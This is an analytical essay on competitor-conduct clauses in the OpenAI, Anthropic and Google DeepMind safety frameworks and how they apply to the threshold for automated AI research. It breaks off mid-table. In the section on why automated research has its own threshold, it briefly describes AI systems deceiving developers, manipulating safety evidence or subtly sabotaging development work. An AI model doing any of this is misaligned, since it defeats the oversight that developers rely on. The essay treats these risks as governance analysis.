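# Clauses on competitors' conduct in AI safety frameworks, and their use when AI research is automated

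## Safety frameworks and the threshold for automated AI research

A safety framework is a document in which an advanced AI company sets out in advance which model abilities would require which protections, and who in the company decides. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Around the end of 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with such frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR is a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

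The companies wrote these rules for themselves and can change them. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and amends it with the approval of its board. California and the European Union now have legal requirements that overlap with the frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to address those requirements and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

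A competitor-conduct clause is a provision in a safety framework that makes the developer's safety requirements depend on what other developers do. For instance, OpenAI may lower its safeguards under some conditions if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, and Anthropic's firmest promises to delay depend on its rivals' positions.

Such clauses raise a particular problem for safety-motivated labs, meaning companies that justify building frontier AI (the most capable AI of the day) by saying that their participation makes the outcome safer. Anthropic is the clearest example. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the company as "an AI safety and research company". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies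 that govern it, so in a world where many actors can build it, how they do so matters enormously. OpenAI has made a related but looser claim. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with the company's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and with a commitment to develop it safely. That is a promise about OpenAI's own behavior, not quite a claim that the world is safer because OpenAI builds frontier AI.

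### How a framework works

The core of a framework is an if-then rule. The company picks a kind of catastrophe, works out what a model would need to be able to do to cause it, and defines that ability as a capability threshold. It then tests its models. If one crosses the threshold, the company must add stronger safeguards, such as tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), monitoring, limits on use, or tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. If the company doesn't have those safeguards, it holds the model back or, at the highest capability levels, stops developing it.

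OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. At "High", a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At "Critical", a model opens a route to severe harm that has no precedent. Before a release, staff run automated tests with warning scores set in advance. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If these tests leave doubt, the company can order "deep dives", such as attacks on the model by human experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are enough.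 The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision under the oversight of a board committee.

In practice, assessments are less clear-cut than the scheme. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each of its real thresholds as an early warning. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges in an older test set and none of 13 in a newer one. The company concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the threshold itself, and kept extra protections in place as a precaution. On tests of AI research skill, the model beat its predecessors but stayed well below the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind cleared it for release. When the company can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, its policy is to apply protections as though it had.

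### Why automated research has a threshold of its own

Most thresholds concern what an outsider could do with a model, such as making a pathogen. The research automation threshold is the level at which AI can replace AI researchers or greatly speed up AI progress. It concerns what the developer itself does with the model, so the danger can arise before anyone else has access.

OpenAI expects that a major acceleration in AI research could produce new capabilities and risks faster than its present oversight could identify and address them, including risks to human control of the system itself. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, adds that automated AI research could by itself make every other threat on the company's list develop very quickly. Anthropic publishes a general report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If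 a new generation of models arrived every four weeks, the pace OpenAI uses to illustrate its Critical level, three to six generations would pass between reports. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. At a four-week pace, the next generation could arrive before that analysis came out.

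The other worry is that AI systems could corrupt the evidence used to judge their safety. A developer decides whether a model is safe by running tests, reading logs and analyzing the results, which is the kind of research work that models are learning to do. Anthropic warns that at this threshold AI systems might carry out much of the analysis behind the risk assessment while also being good at deception and at obscuring evidence. It therefore recommends that developers examine the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. Google DeepMind describes a related danger, in which a capable but untrusted AI assistant subtly subverts the development work it has been given. Extra time would help a company with the first worry, but much less with this one if the company spends that time collecting more evidence from the same models.

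Google DeepMind also warns that malicious actors could use automated research to build dangerous AI of their own, and that a large gap in research automation between countries or companies could destabilize politics or concentrate economic power. It did not try to quantify any of these dangers, because the scenarios are abstract and have no historical data behind them. Instead, the company used overall judgment to set its thresholds at levels where it saw "a meaningful need for heightened mitigations". The OpenAI and Anthropic documents contain no evidence that either company had a firmer basis for its own numbers.

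### The definitions

OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every researcher at the company "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against what those researchers could do in 2024.

A model reaches the Critical level when it is "capable of recursively self improving", meaning that it can fully automate AI research. Either of two indicators is enough to establish this. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, an AI system that does research independently and better than people. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The company must be able to sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

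Under the lagging indicator, a company that waits three months to confirm that a pace of four weeks per generation is lasting will have built about three new generations by then. Early warning therefore depends mostly on the leading indicator, which is vaguer. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, criticizes this vagueness, arguing that models already outperform people at some narrow tasks and that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling that apart from a "superhuman" research scientist. The post also points out that in OpenAI's published safety assessment of its GPT-5.5 model, outside organizations had tested biological and cyber abilities, but none had evaluated self-improvement.

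Anthropic has one threshold with two routes to it. On the first, Anthropic determines that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and it has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in the overall capabilities of AI.
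- The comparison is with two baselines, and the new rate has to be double both. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without them, over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
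- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The words "or expects" matter because they let the company count the threshold as met based on a forecast. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company did this in November 2026.

To "double the rate" of AI progress means to fit two ordinary years of progress into one. In Anthropic's worked example, computing power triples in an ordinary year, and so does algorithmic efficiency, meaning that the same computation goes three times as far. The year's "effective scale-up" is therefore 3 × 3 = 9 times. Because these gains multiply, two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold in this example is an 81-fold scale-up in a year, rather than the 18-fold one that doubling the 9 would suggest.

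Doubling researchers' productivity is a much weaker condition than doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic's stated reason is that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, and a calculation based on its figures shows why. Suppose AI doubles the pace at which researchers improve algorithms but doesn't affect the supply of chips. Over a year, chips would contribute a factor of 3 and algorithms 3 × 3 = 9, for a total of 27, or one and a half ordinary years of progress. To reach 81, or two ordinary years of progress, with the same chips, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 27, three times their usual pace. And researchers who work twice as fast probably won't improve algorithms twice as fast, because they still have to wait for experiments to run.

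Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. This could mean doubled progress or doubled productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress. The July version specified that a company has not crossed the threshold if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays flat or slows because of some other constraint. In that situation there could be a strong case for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate, and Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". It concedes that this has been hard to turn into a workable test.

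The July choice addresses the concern about speed better than the concern about evidence. A developer could hand most of its safety analysis to models during a year of flat overall progress, and the second route wouldn't detect it. Anthropic partly covers this gap with another threshold, which applies to models with enough access and autonomy to make sabotage plausible.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two levels for AI's role in AI research. The company expects them to arrive together, but either alone could signal danger. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" once people have used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. The company gives no figure for "substantially". A model reaches "automation level 1" when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on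 improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. Neither level had been reached by October 2026, judging by the documentation for the Gemini 4 Argon model that the forecasting service FutureSearch cited that month.

Models would meet these definitions at different times, so two companies with identical models could honestly report different results. Anthropic's threshold for pace is a doubling, which would come well before OpenAI's fivefold increase, although the baselines differ. Anthropic would also count models that cost up to five times as much as the staff they could replace, while Google DeepMind requires rough cost parity.

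This threshold is also harder to test for than others. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote about an earlier version of its threshold that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Google DeepMind can look at how much its own work has sped up, rather than relying on test scores alone, because it doesn't expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does itself. However, outsiders can't easily see that kind of evidence.

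### What each framework demands by default

The three companies have made quite different commitments about what they will do if they reach their thresholds and do not use any clause about competitors.

At both the acceleration and automation levels, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk use inside the company. It can continue developing the model without a safety case, but only if security is adequate. It measures security on a scale from the research institute RAND, on which higher levels protect model weights against stronger attackers. It recommends level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. Level 4 may involve isolating the weights and strengthening data center security, and Google DeepMind accepts that this may slow innovation considerably.

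Anthropic keeps two lists. One holds its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- fund ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles;
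- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined;
- publish the status of all this in its risk reports, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, and it recorded the goal of outdoing its bug bounty participants on safeguards against biological weapons as complete in October.

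The other list contains recommendations for the whole industry, which are considerably more demanding. Anthropic proposes that a developer make a strong argument for three claims. The first is that the model would not make any user or thief, including one backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at around RAND's level 4. The second is that the same holds for malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. The third is that the models themselves are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own initiative, and the argument for this should account for the possibility that evidence has been tampered with.

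Anthropic uses the items in the second list to guide its planning and lobbying, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". So crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige the company to stop. It must report on the risks and explain whether the benefits justify them, and it says it would strongly consider a pause. If it leaves important parts out of a published risk report on a model past the threshold, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Anthropic calls such a model "highly capable", and its firmest commitments about competitors depend on that label.

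OpenAI has the strictest rule of the three, at least on paper. At the High level of self-improvement, OpenAI specifically requires only security controls that meet the High standard, and treats the level mainly as a deadline for investing in safety research and operations. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A separate rule requires safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI ever plans to release the model, so specifying them is not enough.

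In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written that Critical standard, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that month. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

The closest thing to a test of the rule came in August 2026 and concerned hacking, where the instruction at the Critical level is the same. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended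 for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller ones went ahead. A security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had also contributed to the slowdown.

OpenAI had determined only that Astra might be Critical, so the episode is an imperfect test of the halt. It did take the company time and money. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But development of Astra never stopped altogether, and OpenAI did not say in either announcement whether the new controls were the Critical standard that its framework had not specified.

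## OpenAI's clause on rivals without comparable safeguards

OpenAI's precautions with Astra took time, which a competitor that skipped them could have used to get ahead. Section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, "Marginal risk", addresses this kind of situation by allowing OpenAI to lower its own safeguards if another developer goes ahead with a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A model's marginal risk is the amount it adds to total risk, given the risk that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI listed the provision among the key changes in the second version of the framework, in April 2025.

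OpenAI reasons that a rival's poorly protected system could significantly raise the baseline risk of severe harm in the world, and so "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Suppose a rival released a model with no filters that could guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. Anyone ChatGPT refused could use that model instead. OpenAI's filters would then prevent fewer attacks than before, but would still get in the way of legitimate biologists.

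### The trigger and the three conditions

Before it can use the clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. A forecast that a rival will soon do so isn't enough. A single such developer meets this condition, even if all the others have comparable safeguards.

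OpenAI may then adjust the level of safeguards it requires "in that capability area". A rival's reckless biology model, for instance, would give it no grounds to relax its rules on cybersecurity. There are three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim. The stated purpose is to avoid a race to the bottom on safety.

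The condition on overall risk matters most, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it. The word "meaningfully" is not quantified and allows some increase in risk. *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an article on the news site The Decoder, omits the word and so describes a stricter condition. How much a second dangerous system adds to the risk from the first also depends on the kind of danger, and automated research is a harder case than the pathogen example.

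The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak, since almost any measure would meet it if the rival had no safeguards. It also compares safeguards rather than the danger that remains after them, so a company with a far more capable model could have better safeguards and still pose the greater risk. The comparison would also be hard to make. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called OpenAI's High standard "super vague", saying that it was unclear how much assurance against misuse or misbehaving models would suffice, and that nobody could judge a level of security from such general principles.

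Public acknowledgement is the easiest condition for outsiders to check, but OpenAI set no deadline for it and did not specify how much detail it would give. The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

OpenAI's blog post announcing the new framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the trigger more narrowly than the framework does. The post mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, whereas the framework covers one that might "develop or release" it. The framework's change log also mentions only release. The difference is large for automated research, because a company could use a model to speed up its own work for months without releasing it. Such a rival could trigger the clause as the framework words it, but not as the blog post does. The difference is fairly small for weapons, because outsiders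 can't misuse a model until they get access to it.

The framework is the governing document, so its wider wording presumably prevails. A trigger under that wording is also harder to confirm, because OpenAI would have to establish what a competitor is doing in private and how well it is protecting the system.

### Baseline risk in section 4.2

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using section 4.3. Under the ordinary process in section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model. It considers the model's capability, the harms that could follow, the safeguards and how well they work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate that baseline, the group reviews other companies' deployed models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards.

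OpenAI doesn't specify whether a high baseline should make the group more lenient or more cautious. However, its change log describes a "focus on marginal risk, including the context of other systems available on the market". That suggests leniency, because the more dangerous the models people can already use, the less risk OpenAI's model adds and the less protection it needs to pass.

None of the conditions in section 4.3 applies to this judgment. The group can rely on whatever public evidence exists, OpenAI doesn't have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and it has no specific duty to announce that a rival's conduct affected the outcome. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which could include an argument about the baseline, but it may summarize or redact what it publishes.

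Formally, section 4.3 lowers the requirement, while section 4.2 can make an unchanged requirement easier to meet. Outsiders might be unable to tell which one OpenAI had used, because either way they would see a model with weaker safeguards than OpenAI would have required if it had no rivals. A company that wanted to avoid an embarrassing public acknowledgement would have a reason to prefer section 4.2. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used it this way, but the framework would let it do so quietly. The main limit is that section 4.2 counts only systems that others have deployed, so it would be hard to apply to a rival's secret research system.

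Rivals' progress can't change whether a model crosses a threshold, at least where OpenAI has fixed the point of comparison. OpenAI measures High biological capability against the tools available in 2021, and High self-improvement against what its researchers could do in 2024. Rivals can still affect how much protection OpenAI requires once a model has crossed a threshold.

### Who makes the decision

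OpenAI set out no special procedure for section 4.3, so its usual one presumably applies, in which the Safety Advisory Group advises and leadership decides. Leadership means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and it can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can decide without the group's participation.

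The chief executive, who is responsible for keeping the company competitive, would also decide whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board itself can overrule the chief executive in this arrangement. OpenAI may ask independent experts for an opinion, but no outsider has to approve a decision to lower safeguards.

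### Applying the clause to self-improvement

At the High level, the clause could change very little. For biological and chemical capability, OpenAI requires High-standard security controls and safeguards against misuse before an external release. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misaligned models when it uses a system widely inside the company. For self-improvement, it specifically requires only the security controls.

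Relaxing the security controls required for self-improvement would probably achieve nothing for OpenAI's current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two models the company launched on November 17, rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. It also rates the model High for biology and chemistry, which requires the same security controls, and Critical for cybersecurity. The clause applies to one capability area at a time, so a rival's lax self-improvement safeguards wouldn't affect the requirements for the other areas.

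The stakes are much higher at the Critical level, where the default is a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. If a rival were already producing a new generation of models every four weeks, the pace OpenAI uses as its example, an eight-week halt would put OpenAI two generations further behind. The clause could shorten or remove the halt only if a halt counts as a "level of safeguards".

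There is a good argument that the clause doesn't apply to the requirement to stop. OpenAI has to stop because it hasn't yet worked out which safeguards would be adequate, so there is no standard to lower. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival also seems to assume that it has safeguards to compare. And the framework describes Critical models as severe dangers that call for "extreme caution", which is hard to reconcile with an exemption from the main precaution. If this is right, OpenAI could use the clause only after specifying a Critical standard, which it could then lower.

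The opposing argument, that the clause lets OpenAI adjust the halt, also rests on the wording. The clause covers rivals with Critical systems as well as High ones. The framework's table of thresholds lists the halt under "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", alongside ordinary requirements for security and misuse protection, so OpenAI classed the halt with the safeguards that the clause lets it adjust. Two *Fortune* journalists, Goldman and Kahn (2025), also read the clause broadly. They reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

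The reading that exempts the halt from the clause fits the text somewhat better, but it may not constrain OpenAI much in practice, because OpenAI writes the Critical standard itself. If a rival reached the Critical level, OpenAI could end the halt by specifying a modest standard, without using section 4.3. It would still have to show that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk during development, but the Safety Advisory Group can consider baseline risk when judging that too, at least if the rival has deployed its system.

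The Astra episode further blurs the distinction between a halt and a safeguard requirement. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new security controls, but the news site Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the slowdown. If OpenAI considers such a partial pause a halt, then a halt works much like a safeguard requirement, and the company could more easily argue that the clause applies to halts.

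### Reactions in April 2025

Critics noticed the clause immediately. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". In his view, AI companies were openly racing to build uncontrollable systems despite admitting the risks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that nothing the companies said about safety was fixed and that competition drove their decisions.

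Neither man discussed the three conditions in the remarks that the journalists quoted. OpenAI wrote one of those conditions specifically to prevent a race to the bottom. That doesn't fully answer Tegmark, since a company can keep its safeguards slightly stronger than a rival's and still weaken them as the rival does. Marcus's claim is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's later decision, in August 2026, to slow its own training while its rivals were free to continue. OpenAI would have had little reason to do that if competition alone governed its decisions.

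Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, was concerned about a pattern of companies releasing the safety documentation they had promised after launching their models, or not at all. Earlier in the week of the *Fortune* article, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The clause depends on such documentation because OpenAI needs evidence about a rival's safeguards and has to provide evidence about its own.

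Other experts welcomed the new framework, particularly its clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update at all. He also accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, but his complaint was about the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models, not the clause. The clause was only one of the changes to the release rules. According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, while the new framework allowed it to release a model rated High with adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did.

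OpenAI said it made the overall update because stronger models would need more planning, it was releasing models more often, more companies were producing frontier models, and it had learned from experience. It presented the clause itself as a way of maintaining responsible safeguards and "reinforcing responsible practices across the industry" if another company released a dangerous system. The requirement to stay more protective than that company partly supports this description. However, it is hard to see how OpenAI lowering its own safeguards would make a careless rival more careful.

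### The position in late 2026

The April 2025 framework still appears to be in force, although OpenAI has been working on a successor since at least August. On August 18, in its announcement about the training pause, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported the next day that another version was in preparation. In late September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this.

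Meanwhile, Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which OpenAI had expected to address with a new framework. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, the company designated it the first model at that level and described the safeguards it required. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI based its case for the release on its own protections, including stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. The episode also supports the suspicion that how firmly a halt at the Critical level binds OpenAI depends on the standard it chooses to write, since the company set out its requirements in a blog post without waiting to revise the framework.

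Self-improvement ratings have risen more slowly. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached High. GPT-6.2 Astra did in November, but GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at this level that it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an internal model reached High earlier. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for admitting the rating. He noted that the company had also increased monitoring and checked the model's alignment, but he did not expect these steps to be enough "if it mattered most".

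The step to Critical would matter far more, and it's less clear how OpenAI would detect it. The system card has sections on the tests OpenAI used to assess Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity. For self-improvement, its sections instead cover tests for High and "additional informational assessments".

OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. It contains no clause about competitors, so lowering safeguards under section 4.3 would not release OpenAI from this commitment. But OpenAI determines the acceptable levels. The document also applies mainly to models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight, so it offers less protection when OpenAI uses a system privately to automate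 research.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, does not appear to replace either framework. It covers containing models during research, testing and monitoring them inside the company, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. It has no section on other developers.

There is no sign that OpenAI has ever invoked section 4.3. Doing so would require a public acknowledgement, and the company made none in its two August announcements, where it would have been most useful. At the time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters of the urgent need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", eWeek reported, but the company did not treat that prospect as a reason to relax its safeguards. It is harder to rule out that OpenAI quietly used baseline risk under section 4.2, because that would not leave a public acknowledgement.

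OpenAI has since argued for restraining all developers at once. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it backed collective action among frontier labs to pace development, and government measures to change their incentives. In another policy post, it promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. If those efforts succeeded, there would be fewer rivals without comparable safeguards to trigger the clause. When OpenAI announced the coming revision in August, it did not say whether it would keep section 4.3.

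## Anthropic's provisions on competitors, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has rewritten its provisions on competitors twice since 2023, giving their conduct more weight each time, while OpenAI has kept the one clause it wrote.

### The emergency exception of 2023

In the first version of its policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause if its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to protect them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

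The one exception was an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic could envisage loosening its restrictions substantially. In its example, a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help with the defense. Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with government guidance, called this "a narrow case".

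The exception was for defense, since Anthropic might need a more powerful model to stop the bad actor. In a footnote, Anthropic rejected a different kind of justification, that its own model would add little to a danger that already existed. It would measure a model's danger against a baseline that left out other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do the same. A commercial rival's weak safeguards therefore gave Anthropic no grounds to weaken its own.

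### The wider exception of 2024

That changed with version 2.0, on October 15, 2024. In a footnote to the rule for amending the policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic kept the footnote in version 2.1, in March 2025, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that May.

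This was a marginal-risk argument, of the kind Anthropic had rejected thirteen months earlier. The new exception was also much easier to use. The other developer didn't have to be malicious, the catastrophe didn't have to be imminent, and Anthropic didn't have to consult any government first. Instead, Anthropic committed that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate that risk down to acceptable levels.

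In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund call the footnote an "escape clause" and point out that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic didn't include the footnote in its list of the most notable changes in version 2.0.

The footnote came six months before OpenAI's clause and was looser in several ways. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has already developed or released a dangerous system, while Anthropic could act if it expected one to do so soon. OpenAI also has to assess whether the change would meaningfully increase overall risk, whereas Anthropic just stated that its own contribution would be small. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic didn't have to stay more protective than the rival. But Anthropic did have to argue for regulation, which OpenAI's clause doesn't require. The footnote was also part of the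 rule for amending the policy, so lowering the safeguards would presumably have required the board's approval and a new public version of the policy before the change took effect.

The exception could have greatly affected the safeguards for automated research. Version 2.2 required security strong enough to stop state-level adversaries from stealing the weights of a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also expected to require an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic could have lowered both requirements if a rival had been about to reach that level of capability without equivalent measures.

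Version 2.2 had another, less visible provision that rivals could affect. Before releasing a model that needed stronger protections, Anthropic had to show that attackers were very unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". Version 2.2 did not specify whether those tools included other companies' models. If they did, every dangerous model that a rival released would have made this test easier to pass. Baseline risk can have a similar effect under section 4.2 of OpenAI's framework.

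### The reversal in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, has no such footnote. This version introduced the split between the company's own plans and the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Because the split made the strictest safeguards depend on rivals' conduct from the start, Anthropic no longer needed the footnote.

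Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors fell short. It now starts from a lower level and adopts stronger protections only if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to build security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model that can automate research, unless Anthropic decided to use the exception. Version 3.0 recommends that level of security but doesn't require it, so Anthropic no longer needs an exception to go ahead without it.

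The change matters most at the research automation threshold. Anthropic expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will meet the industry-wide recommendations on its own for models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It expects the same for models that could carry out sabotage. For models that could automate AI research, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, and writes that it can't unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

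Anthropic's own plans don't depend on what rivals do, but they aren't fully binding. Many of them come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company can revise and describes as "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even its unilateral commitments.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justified the change by describing a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all acted carefully, but a party that does so alone may achieve little or even make things worse. The argument has four steps:

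- The overall risk of catastrophe depends on what all AI developers do.
- If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace.
- The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.
- The world could therefore end up less safe than if that developer had continued.

Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also wrote that its previous policy had promised to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description omits the footnote, which had let Anthropic take other developers into account for the previous sixteen months.

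The collective-action argument works well against a promise to pause for as long as necessary, whatever anyone else does. It is weaker against a short delay, since a company that stops for a month could still do safety research afterward. Automated research narrows that difference, because a rival could make several months of ordinary progress in that month. But Anthropic could still have promised a delay of limited length, and the argument doesn't explain why it didn't.

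Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but they think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals. They suggest minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a rule requiring board approval to deploy models above a certain capability. These would be a relatively small burden and wouldn't leave Anthropic far behind.

They also raise the possibility, which the argument overlooks, that a pause could change what competitors and governments do. If Anthropic stopped, it would credibly signal that it considered the risks serious, which might prompt others to address the collective action problem. The third and fourth steps rest on the assumption that the others would carry on regardless. No company had tested that assumption with a full pause when Anthropic wrote version 3.0.

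If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push hard for regulation. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought its lobbying fell short of what its own reasoning called for, although they recognized that the political climate made lobbying difficult.

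### The promises in Appendix A

An appendix to Version 3.0, "Commitments Related to Competitors", contains promises to delay. They depend on where competitors stand and how good Anthropic's evidence of this is. A "highly capable" model is one that meets Anthropic's research automation threshold.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
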